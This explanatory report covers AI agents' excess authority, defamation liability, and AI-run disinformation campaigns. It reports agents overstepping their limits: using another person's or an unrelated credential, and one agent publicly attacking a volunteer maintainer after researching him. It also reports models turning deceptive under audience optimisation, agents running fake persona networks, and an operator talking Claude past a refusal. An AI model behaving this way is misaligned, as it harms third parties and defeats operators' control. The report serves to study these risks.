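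In the manager example, with invented numbers, the envelope allows 0.3 for changing data and 0.1 for breadth. Editing Jenkins's record uses exactly those amounts, so the excess is zero. A command that rewrites the whole table scores 0.9 for breadth and has an excess of 0.8, even if Jenkins ends up with the right manager. The attempt still counts if the environment blocks the command.

The excess then lowers the reward that the model learns from. Leaving out some smaller terms, the reward is

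*R* = 0.60*S* + 0.20*E* − 0.20*P* − 0.75*B*

where *S* is task success, *E* is whether the agent gathered the evidence it needed, *P* is a penalty based mainly on the excess, and *B* is the severity of any blocked action. An agent that does nothing avoids both penalties but gives up the 0.60 for success, so the model can't score well by refusing everything.

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks and tested it in 2,896 runs on 500 other tasks. Safe success, meaning the model completed the task properly without using excess authority, rose from 64.36% to 98.48%. Runs that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Total task success reached 99.27%, so the model did not become safer by completing fewer tasks.

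However, the counts imply that the untrained model completed about 69% of runs, so roughly nine tenths of the gain in safe success came from finishing more tasks and only a tenth from using less authority.

At first, the habit also transferred poorly to ToolPrivBench. With the benchmark's default prompt, the rate of over-privileged selection was 45.2% before training and 45.0% after. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on the benchmark's style of failure and escalation. The rate fell to 38.05%, or 26.65% when the prompt also contained a least-privilege instruction, and the model completed slightly more scenarios. Training seems to help most in situations that resemble the training tasks.

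The evidence comes from one small model, and the training was unstable. Three runs with different random seeds reached safe success rates of 86.0%, 97.6% and 86.3% on a smaller test, and the main results come from the best run. Tu and Tu recommend using the method alongside permission checks and isolation, which apply whatever the model chooses.

### From simulated tools to deployed agents

With simulated tools, researchers can isolate an agent's choice by making six tools equally capable, making three of them fail on cue, and running the same scenario hundreds of times without risking a real database. Comparisons between conditions are therefore more trustworthy than the rates. A real agent may have no database-wide tool, in which case a preference for one is harmless, or it may have several and work with services that fail every hour. Because the tools' replies are prewritten, these tests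 also can't show how much damage a choice would have done, or whether the agent would have noticed and repaired it.

Two papers test agents in more realistic settings. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) introduces GrantBox, a test environment with ten real MCP servers and 122 tools for managing cloud infrastructure, databases and personal data. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran complete coding products in isolated environments and counted actions outside the scope of a harmless request. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products and was lowest in one that asks before continuing. Testing a model on its own may therefore be a poor guide to how often a product built on it will overstep.

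The prompt's wording also affected the results. When Qu and colleagues removed the passage stating what the user had authorised, the share of scenarios in which Claude Code overstepped rose from zero to 17.1%.

Capable models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. To reduce this risk, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) started from 100 real coding sessions and had another model continue them, writing both the user's messages and the tools' replies. The three tested models rarely went far beyond the user's request. They averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on a scale from 1 (least concerning) to 10 (most concerning).

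The rates behind these averages varied widely between situations. In one, the service rejected the agent's own credentials while a colleague's were in a nearby file, and the agents used the colleague's in 1 to 6 runs out of 100. That is far below most of the ToolPrivBench rates, but the two aren't directly comparable, because taking someone else's key is more obviously wrong than calling a tool the operator has provided. The PocketOS agent did something similar in a live system, using a key from an unrelated file after a credential mismatch. That incident shows that the behaviour occurs outside tests, but not how often.

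## Can an AI agent defame someone, and who is liable?

An agent can publish a statement that meets the legal test for defamation, but the victim cannot sue the agent, because the law does not treat software as a person. Any liability falls on the operator, the model's developer, or perhaps the platform that carried the statement. No known court decision settles which of them is liable for a post that an agent wrote and published by itself. The existing cases concern chatbots and search summaries. The best-documented attack by an agent, on a volunteer programmer in February 2026, has not led to a ruling.

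### A rejected code change and a public attack

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, and volunteers help maintain it. On 10 February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on the code-hosting site GitHub proposed replacing one function in the library's code with a faster equivalent wherever this was safe. The opening message, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, cited a benchmark in which the time fell by 36%, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds.

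Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The account's website identified it as an AI agent. Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, notes that the task was labeled "Good first issue", which projects use for easy tasks suited to newcomers.

The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then searched GitHub for Shambaugh's past work and found that the project had accepted similar speed improvements from him. It wrote a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and hypocrisy because the project had accepted his 25% improvement but not the agent's 36% improvement. It published the post on its own website and linked to it in a comment on the closed proposal. The agent also published *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a log of the episode with the commands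 it ran. The log lists the post and the comment under the heading "Counterattack", and one of the lessons at the end is "Research is weaponizable".

Shambaugh responded with a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog, titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and reconstructed the account's activity from GitHub's records. The agent had worked at regular intervals for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours into that run. It published an apology before the run ended but left the original post online.

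The operator came forward anonymously later that month. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh quotes in a later post on The Shamblog, the agent ran on OpenClaw, the same program that *Agents of Chaos* tested. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to schedule its own checks of GitHub, respond to comments and write a public blog about its work. Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, and when the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me".

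The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out. When the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator only told it to "act more professional." The agent kept running for six days after the post, and the operator has not explained why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes the operator's apology, which applied only if the "experiment" had personally harmed Shambaugh.

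OpenClaw gives each agent a text file that describes its personality, and the operator published Rathbun's. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to champion free speech and not to stand down when it was right. "The Only Real Rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was fair game. The file contained none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. The agent could edit the file, and the operator could not say when the lines about standing firm and free speech had first appeared.

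### What made publication possible

The agent needed two tools for the attack. GitHub's command-line program let it search Shambaugh's public history and comment on the proposal, and a standard program for uploading files let it add pages to its website. No security control failed, because both programs used accounts set up for the agent and GitHub accepted the requests as it would have from any user.

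The agent needed to be able to comment because fixing bugs involves proposing changes and discussing them. It had much less need for a public blog. The operator wanted the blog as a convenient way to see what the agent was doing, and a private log would have worked as well. Without the blog, the agent could still have attacked Shambaugh in the comment thread, but the project's maintainers can delete comments there, while they had no control over the agent's own site.

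As a security measure, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with separate accounts. This kept the operator's personal data out of the agent's reach but did not protect the strangers the agent wrote about.

The agent's tools were not clearly excessive under OWASP's test of intended operation, because the operator intended the agent to blog and to argue with maintainers. Its autonomy was clearly excessive, because a public accusation against a named person is hard to undo and the operator's standing instruction was to reply without asking. An approval step would at least have shown the text to someone before it was posted.

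### Did the operator order the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI. These are personal estimates from the target of the attack, although he sets out the evidence on each side in unusual detail.

He has good grounds for ruling out a human author. The research and several posts of around 1,000 words appeared too quickly for a person to have written them by hand, and they contained obviously invented facts. Their style differs from that of the operator's statement, which has spelling mistakes and uses a different apostrophe character. A troll would also have had little reason to apologise and then attack nobody else.

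Most of this evidence shows that a model wrote the post, and much less bears on whether somebody asked for it. If an operator had requested the post in a ten-word message in the seventh hour, the GitHub record would look the same. Shambaugh accepts that someone could have steered the agent for part of the run. Willison thought the behaviour plausible for an OpenClaw agent acting alone, but pointed out that prompting an agent to do such things is trivial.

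The operator's denial is also weak evidence, because it is anonymous and the operator has a reason to appear uninvolved. One line of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", apparently with a "not" missing. The personality file fits the behaviour, and a matching copy appears in one of the agent's posts. But the operator could upload to the same blog, so that copy doesn't independently confirm the file. The messages between the operator and the agent would probably settle the matter, but they are not public.

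An unprompted attack therefore seems more likely than not, but the case is weaker evidence of spontaneous retaliation than many retellings suggest. The 75% also includes both the possibility that the operator wrote a combative personality file and paid little attention to the results, and the possibility that the agent gradually rewrote the file itself. Shambaugh suspects a mixture, and argues that the answer makes little difference to future victims because either way they face harassment that is easy to carry out and untraceable. It could matter a good deal in court, where liability may depend on what the operator knew or should have foreseen.

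### A false accusation sent to a mailing list

*Agents of Chaos* describes a case in which it is clear who gave the order. After the two-week study ended, a researcher impersonated the owner of the agent Ash, using the display-name trick that had worked before. She told Ash that someone called Haman Harasha was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. She then told it to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

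Shapira and colleagues report that Ash sent the accusation to everyone on its mailing list and to others, and that several recipients asked the researcher about it within minutes. According to a label on the session record, Ash contacted more than 50 agents. Ash also tried to post on Moltbook but failed because of a temporary suspension unrelated to the experiment.

The message did not damage a living person's reputation, because the name in it is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther. The test showed how an agent can help spread an accusation. The researcher invented the charge, and the agent supplied a list of contacts and a sender they recognised. If the message had named a real person, the impersonator would have been the obvious person to sue. It is less clear whether the owner, who knew nothing about it, would also have been liable.

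### The elements of defamation

Defamation law varies between countries and between American states, but a claim in the United States generally requires four things. Suppose a building firm's AI agent posts reviews of suppliers and wrongly writes that a named roofer has a fraud conviction.

- *A false statement of fact.* A court can check whether the roofer has a conviction. "Overpriced and rude" would be opinion. The statement must also be about an identifiable person or company.
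- *Publication.* In law, this means that the statement reached at least one person other than its subject. A single email is enough.
- *Fault.* A private person usually has to show at least negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure has had to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Hostility is not required.
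- *Harm.* The roofer may have lost customers, standing in the community or peace of mind. Some states, including Delaware, presume harm for certain grave accusations. Tennessee does not.

The post about Shambaugh might well fail this test. He called it defamatory on his blog, and press reports repeated the word, but no court is known to have considered the post. On 9 March 2026 he told Jim Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, "I don't feel the post was libelous". He thought the untrue parts were not seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. Charges such as prejudice and insecurity also look more like opinion than fact.

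The harm was also limited because Shambaugh understood what the agent was, was not afraid, and had time to publish a rebuttal the same day. Even so, by his count, about a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. Someone with less technical knowledge who was falsely accused of a crime would be in a much worse position.

### Why a post differs from a chatbot's answer

A chatbot can meet the publication requirement for defamation by giving a single user a false answer about someone else. When an agent posts or sends the same words, it changes who reads them and in what circumstances.

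The user of a chatbot chose to question a machine, has probably seen a warning about errors, and can ask for a source. The roofer's prospective customers see only a review, never accepted the chatbot company's terms, and may not know that a model wrote the text. An agent can also deliver an accusation to the people whose opinion matters most to the victim. Rathbun posted a link to its accusation on matplotlib's page, where Shambaugh's fellow maintainers would see it.

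Evidence of a public post is also easier to collect, because anyone can save the post with its date and URL. A chatbot may word its answer differently each time, and often only the company can find out who received it.

Publication and harm should therefore be easier to prove when an agent posts the statement. Fault is likely to be harder to prove, because it depends on a person's knowledge or carelessness, and nobody may have read the post before it appeared. A chatbot's answer raises the same difficulty, and the outcomes of the first lawsuits have depended largely on it.

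### Lawsuits over chatbots and search summaries

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely answered that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. The court first allowed the claim to proceed, according to *Defamation in the AI Age*, an account of such cases by the law firm Haynes Boone. On 19 May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

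The court asked whether a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, and whether Riehl himself believed it. It also relied on the warnings that OpenAI showed users. Walters had argued that OpenAI was at fault because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that ChatGPT made things up. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. The ruling depended heavily on one conversation with one sceptical reader, so it is much less reassuring for the operator of an agent that posts in public.

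Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has firmer evidence of harm. It sued Google on 11 March 2025 over a false claim that the contractor had settled a case with the state's attorney general about deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers told the company they had cancelled contracts after finding the claim through Google. Google moved the case to federal court, and in July 2025 Wolf River asked to have it sent back to state court. Haynes Boone lists that request as pending, and no decision on the defamation claim itself is known.

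The activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck has sued two companies, including Meta, which he sued in Delaware in 2025 over statements by its chatbot. Meta settled that August and took him on as an adviser on AI bias, so the court never ruled on liability. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) describes the difficulty with chatbot text, which feels authored although no human wrote it.

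His case against Google has gone further. It lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false claims that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. On 24 July 2026, in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss it. She did not decide whether Google was liable, because at this stage a Delaware court has to accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and ask only whether he could succeed. She also did not decide whether an AI system's output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for its motion that it can.

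The case differs from Walters's mainly because Google had already received complaints. Starbuck had complained publicly about its chatbot since December 2023, and his written notices reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements came after these notices. Adams held that the right people at Google might have known about the falsehoods and failed to act, which could support a finding of actual malice. She did not have the notices themselves, so it remains unclear whether they identified the same statements.

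Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weak. He alleges that Google's chatbot admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users and being deliberately biased against him. The only apparent source for both claims is the chatbot he accuses of inventing facts. Adams allowed them because the rules required her to draw inferences in his favour. They could easily fail once Google produces its records. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, covers how permissive Delaware's rules are at this stage.

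German courts have been quicker to treat generated text as the company's own statement. By early July 2026, the Munich Regional Court had issued a preliminary injunction against Google over an AI summary that wrongly linked two local publishing companies to fraud (UTS, 2026). The summary appeared when people searched for the companies together with the word "scam". Google's system gave a similar answer on 10 February 2026, after the companies had sent a formal warning. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* explains that the court regarded the summary as an independent answer, not a list of links, because it combined several sources into a structure found in none of them.

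Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defence, which resembles the one that helped OpenAI in Georgia. The ruling is not final. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that Google has said it will appeal.

A September 2025 order from Hamburg's regional court comes closer to the case of an agent that posts. The court provisionally barred xAI from spreading a false claim that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. xAI's chatbot Grok had made the claim in a public reply from its own account on X, and the court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by letting it appear there. On that reasoning, the owner of an account may be responsible for an automated post that no employee saw. But the order was preliminary, and Grok was replying to a user rather than choosing a target itself.

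### Operator, developer or platform

A small Canadian case supports holding the operator responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, held the company responsible for all the information on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it doesn't settle defamation claims by third parties, because Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which protects a person who relies on a false statement. Its reasoning still applies fairly well to defamation by agents, because an operator decides what an agent can do and benefits from its work.

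The operator can also stop the agent by withdrawing its passwords, removing its publishing tool or switching it off, which is more control than any employer has over an employee. A comment from Rathbun's account wrongly argued that a boss has more control, because a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate while an operator can do little more than add a note to the prompt. Rathbun's operator had six days to stop the agent. Adams notes that courts sometimes infer actual malice from a refusal to retract a false statement, so leaving a post online after a complaint could count against an operator who hadn't read it before it was published.

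The main objection to relying on operators is that the fault requirement may reward neglect. Someone who reads an agent's draft and publishes it despite doubts may be reckless, but someone who never reads it has no belief about whether it is true. When the defendant is an organisation, a public figure has to prove actual malice in the particular people responsible for the publication, and with an unattended agent there may be no such person. A court could treat letting an agent publish claims about people without review as careless, or even reckless. Legislators could go further and make operators liable regardless of fault, which would simplify victims' claims but also make a careful operator liable for an agent's single unforeseeable mistake.

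Delaware officials have proposed a different approach, a new legal structure that would give corporate personhood to firms run autonomously. Claims Journal (2026) reports that they unveiled the plan in July. A victim could presumably sue such a firm itself, but could recover no more than the firm's assets. The plan could therefore leave victims worse off if it also shielded the people who set the firm up.

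Developers can do more than operators to make a model less likely to invent facts or attack people, and one improvement reaches every user. Shambaugh thinks AI companies make safety promises they can't necessarily keep, and he would put safeguards on models, agent software and operators. But a developer usually knows nothing about a particular post and can't delete it. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent did, which would make it hard to establish whose model wrote the attack. Other agents run on openly available models, and no company can intervene. The case against a developer is strongest when it also runs the service, as Google does with its search summaries and xAI with Grok, because it can then receive a complaint and block the statement.

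Platforms have the most protection, at least in the United States. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. The Hoover Institution's discussion explains why this protection does not cover text that a company's own AI system generates. GitHub would probably be protected because it only hosted the post about Shambaugh. Rathbun's operator could hardly claim that the post came from an unrelated third party.

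Platforms may nevertheless hold the only information that leads to the operator. Shambaugh told Weiss that finding Rathbun's operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to the email provider, with no guarantee of a name. He wants rules that tie agents to their owners and require platforms to enforce them. Such rules would miss operators who disguise their agents as people, but they would help identify careless ones, who have less reason to hide. Some operators whose agents had harmed nobody would also lose their anonymity.

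During the same dispute, the technology site Ars Technica published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised under his own name. Shambaugh could easily find out whom to ask for a correction.

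## Can language-model agents run a disinformation campaign without people directing it?

On the evidence available by October 2026, language-model agents probably cannot run a disinformation campaign from start to finish without people directing it, although they have performed many of the steps. In the campaigns that AI companies have exposed, people chose the aim and usually the message. A model wrote the posts, kept fake identities consistent and sometimes decided which posts to answer. Most of these campaigns reached few real people. In simulations, agents given only a shared goal worked out how to coordinate. Also in simulations, models trained to win over an audience became less truthful, although nobody asked them to.

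### Who intends the deception

False content counts as disinformation only if someone means to deceive. Suppose a mining company plans a dam, and posts appear claiming, falsely, that an inspector has declared it safe. The intent could lie in different places:

- *A person uses a model as a writer.* An employee asks for 50 posts and publishes them from fake accounts. The intent is the employee's, and the model only supplies text.
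- *A person lets an agent run the accounts.* The employee sets the goal, then leaves the agent to decide what to post, when, and in reply to whom. The intent is still the employee's, even if the employee never reads a single post.
- *An agent turns to deception while pursuing another goal.* The company asks an agent to increase local support for the dam and says nothing about lying. The agent invents the inspection because the story wins support. No person intended the falsehood, so "misinformation" may be the better word, at least until someone at the company notices and lets it continue.

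OWASP's concept of excessive agency fits the last case best, because the company could have prevented the harm by withholding permission to publish. But an employee who wants a network of fake accounts will grant the agent every permission the job needs, so least privilege offers no protection. Any obstacle then has to come from the model's refusals, the developer's monitoring or the social media platform.

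### An influence service with more than 100 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an early example of a model running fake social media accounts. A commercial operator that sold political influence to clients in several countries used it to manage more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. Each account had a persona with its own political alignment.

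Claude kept the personas consistent across both platforms and decided whether each should like, share, comment on or ignore other users' posts. It also wrote comments in the appropriate language and prompts for image generators, and judged the resulting images. The Hacker News (2025) adds that the operator kept the personas in structured records and had the accounts respond with humour when someone accused them of being bots.

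The fake accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. The operator apparently didn't want them to, and aimed for long-term contact and moderate political views. The number of accounts they engaged with doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. If 100 fake accounts split 20,000 contacts evenly, each would have 200, about as many as an active private user might have.

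Anthropic called this kind of operation semi-autonomous. The operator chose the clients' narratives and built the personas, and Claude made the small decisions that would otherwise have required many staff.

### Which steps agents have performed

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers nine more influence operations. Together with the 2025 case, they show how far each step of a campaign has been automated.

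- *Personas.* A Turkish technology company used Claude to build a platform, aimed mainly at Malaysia, that managed over 1,000 fake X accounts. The software "warmed up" each account so that it looked real before use. Another operation copied a real person. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts to imitate his style.
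- *Content.* This is the best-documented step. LKM Company, a French advertising agency, filled about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Claude sometimes rewrote the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences.
- *Timing.* Ordinary software often handles this. One person in Bangladesh ran a script that asked Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube up to a month ahead. The system needed little supervision, but the model had no say in the schedule.
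- *Replies.* Claude chose which posts to answer in the 2025 service. In the MEK-linked operation, an agent held live political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know that they were talking to a machine.
- *Adjustment to reactions.* The evidence is thinnest here. The Malaysian platform tracked likes and views on a dashboard, but a person used the dashboard to set how many artificial views each target should get.

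The MEK-linked operation comes closest to a campaign without human direction. Its shared agent's long-term memory files listed approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection, so it could keep producing content without someone directing each session. A committee still approved material, and managers reviewed it.

Whether a disinformation campaign runs without people directing it depends partly on what counts as directing. In an operation that Anthropic traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator used one file of standing instructions to give Claude the same mission across hundreds of sessions. That is much less supervision than a human team would need, but the aim was still entirely the operator's.

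Other operators use models in a more limited way. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes people who prompted ChatGPT in Russian for social media posts, mostly in English, and asked it to hide signs of their native language. The posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. Little of the deception depended on AI. OpenAI found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the institute angrily disputed press coverage of the findings.

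OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. In this intermediate case, the model helps build the automation and a conventional program runs it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and ordinary social media accounts.

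### Large output, small audiences

Both companies rate campaigns on the six-category Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised and the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Category One means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure.

| Operation | Scale | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Influence service, 2025 | Over 100 accounts | Contact with tens of thousands of accounts, nothing viral |
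| LKM Company | About 70 sites, 8,913 articles, over 300 X accounts | Category Two, little engagement |
| Malaysian platform | Over 1,000 accounts | Category Two, no breakout into real communities |
| Bangladeshi fake news | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Category Three, no evidence of a wider audience |
| Kenyan political posts | Batches of 50 posts | Category One |
| Burke Institute promotion | Posts on five platforms | Low Category Three, Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers |
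| Radio in the Central African Republic | Daily broadcasts | Category Four |

The radio station had the highest rating of any operation in Anthropic's report, but AI had little to do with its reach because the station already had listeners. A Russian-speaking user in Bangui wrote scripts with Claude for the FM station, which an investigative group says the Wagner mercenary organisation created and funded. LKM Company started with 70 unknown websites, and its almost 9,000 articles attracted few readers.

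These ratings probably understate what AI-run campaigns can achieve. Anthropic often bans an operator before the campaign can build an audience, and it can't directly follow the content once it leaves Claude. A company also sees only its own users, and someone who runs an openly available model on private computers leaves no record with any AI company. Successful campaigns may therefore be missing from the reports.

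*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek virality but fits poorly where wide exposure isn't necessary, and gives the 2025 influence service as an example. The MEK-linked agent's private conversations also score low, although a false message from a trusted friend may persuade more than a public post. Neither the scale nor the account counts measure changes in beliefs or votes.

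### Ten accounts with a shared goal

In the deployed cases, people or central software coordinated the accounts. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could coordinate on their own. The study used a simulated social network of 50 accounts, each run by a language model with a personality and a memory. An account could post, comment, re-share and follow others.

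Ten campaign accounts had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles derived from real Twitter users around the 2020 American election. Half of them leaned towards the campaign's view and half against it. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds, and the researchers ran it three times at each of these levels of organisation:

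- *Common goal.* The campaign accounts knew the aim but not who else shared it.
- *Teammate awareness.* They also knew which accounts were on their side.
- *Collective decision-making.* Every five rounds they met in a private channel and reviewed their results. Each proposed three recommendations, and a separate agent merged these into a ranked list of five strategies for the next rounds.

Nobody told the agents how to coordinate. As the level of organisation increased, the campaign accounts formed a denser network, replied to each other more often and more warmly, wrote more similar posts, and re-shared the same material more often. The hashtag caught on sooner and spread for longer. Just knowing who their teammates were made the agents coordinate almost as strongly as the meetings did.

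If that result carries over to real platforms, an operator would hardly need a planning system, because a list of account names would produce most of the coordination. Investigators who look for a command channel might then find none. However, researchers already use dense clusters, similar wording and synchronised sharing to identify human-run campaigns. The agents had no particular reason to hide these patterns, but a real operator would probably tell them to.

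The agents chose their own tactics, but the researchers supplied the goal and, at the higher levels, the list of allies. The campaign also controlled a fifth of all accounts, a larger share than any operator could expect to control on X. The "ordinary users" were language models too, so their adoption of the hashtag is weak evidence of how people would respond.

### A campaign that meets resistance

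Anthropic has run a harder test on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, which summarizes the results, describes simulated social media platforms with moderation and other obstacles. The agent had to carry out a whole operation, either discouraging a candidate's supporters from voting or inflaming divisions within a country. To measure ability separately from willingness, Anthropic used a version of the model with reduced safety training.

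Mythos Preview met 59.5% of the 70 success criteria in the first scenario and 42.1% in the second. The older Claude Opus 4.6 met 54.4% and 33.7%. These percentages do not measure a campaign's chance of success. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview still needed substantial human direction for most operational steps. It was weak at managing networks of personas, coordinating the delivery of content and deceiving people at scale.

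This seems to conflict with the easy coordination that Orlando and colleagues observed, but their agents had a simpler job, because ten accounts re-sharing each other's posts didn't have to avoid removal by a moderator. Anthropic's result is the better guide to a real platform, though it will soon be out of date because the company has since released stronger models.

The version of Mythos Preview with full safety training refused both tasks from the start and scored close to zero. Refusal is so far a strong barrier against open requests, but a weaker one against operators who disguise their purpose. In the Malaysian case, Claude identified one document as material for political defamation, but the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. Refusal also offers no protection when someone has removed the safety training from an openly available model.

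### Deception that nobody ordered

In *Moloch's Bargain*, the deception came from competition for an audience. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to win approval in simulated markets, elections and social media. Performance improved in each setting, and so did the amount of deceptive or harmful content:

| Setting | Gain | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
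| Elections | 4.9% more vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

El and Zou use "disinformation" for false content whether or not a person meant to deceive. The models became less truthful even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful and grounded in the facts. The reward for winning partly overrode the written rule, much as written rules failed to restrain the coding agent at PocketOS.

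The social media figure is a relative increase, so a rise of 188.6% means there was nearly three times as much disinformation as before. If two posts in 100 had originally contained disinformation, the new number would be about six. The gains also came from simulated audiences, which may reward exaggeration more or less than people do.

A company can create similar pressure without retraining a model. An agent that can see which of its posts did well and imitate them can drift in the same direction, though probably more slowly. The dam company's agent could begin with accurate posts about jobs and end up inventing an inspection, without any employee deciding that it should. The company could remove much of this risk by letting the agent adjust the tone and timing of its posts but requiring a person to approve new factual claims.

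Agents can also use deception for goals unrelated to public opinion. In August 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that a test agent had used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer.

### The warning about swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that these abilities will combine. They use "swarm" to mean a group of malicious agents that work together. *Science* published the article in 2026, and its about 22 contributors include the journalist Maria Ressa and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister.

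Schroeder and colleagues argue that language models can produce more propaganda without making it less credible, and can cheaply write falsehoods that people rate as more human-like than those written by humans. Agents that also imitate how people behave in groups could influence beliefs across a whole population. The danger comes largely from the agents appearing to be independent of one another. A resident who distrusts one post about the dam may believe 200 neighbours who seem to have reached the same view separately. The researchers add that the outcome is not predetermined.

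Several parts of a swarm already exist. Deployed systems have maintained persistent identities on more than one platform, and simulated agents have coordinated without a script. The warning is still a forecast, because no documented campaign has combined these abilities with agents that adapt to the public's reactions without supervision.

One objection is that most propaganda was never limited by a shortage of text. LKM Company produced thousands of articles but found few readers, while the Central African radio station reached the public because it had a transmitter. Another objection is that large networks tend to expose themselves. Investigators got a clue when LKM Company's sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

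Both objections describe present campaigns well but are weaker as predictions, because a swarm would not need any single post to spread widely. Its accounts could join existing communities and talk to a few hundred people each, as the 2025 service tried to do, and better agents could vary their wording and timing. Even a method that persuades very few people may be worthwhile if each attempt costs almost nothing. But a platform that limits new accounts, or makes them expensive to create, would raise that cost however good the text is.

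*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) extends the warning to democracy and development in Africa. Anthropic's cases give some reason for that focus, since LKM Company's network published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, and other operations targeted Kenya and the Central African Republic.

### Grok and the permission to publish

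Grok, the xAI chatbot in the Hamburg case, already has an audience, whereas the fake news sites had to find one. When an X user tags Grok in a public conversation, it posts a reply without an employee approving it first.

In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. If so, a person intended the message, and a single edit spread it through many conversations. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model, which for 16 hours had made Grok prone to echo extremist views in users' posts. Such a fault could produce these remarks without anyone intending them. Both explanations come from xAI, which had an interest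 in presenting the faults as narrow and temporary.

As with the agent that attacked Shambaugh, Grok's excessive agency comes more from its autonomy than from its tools, because nothing independent of the model reliably stops a bad reply before publication. In the earlier loss estimate, a faulty instruction raises *p*, the chance of a harmful action, for every reply at once, and *N* is the number of replies Grok posts before someone intervenes.

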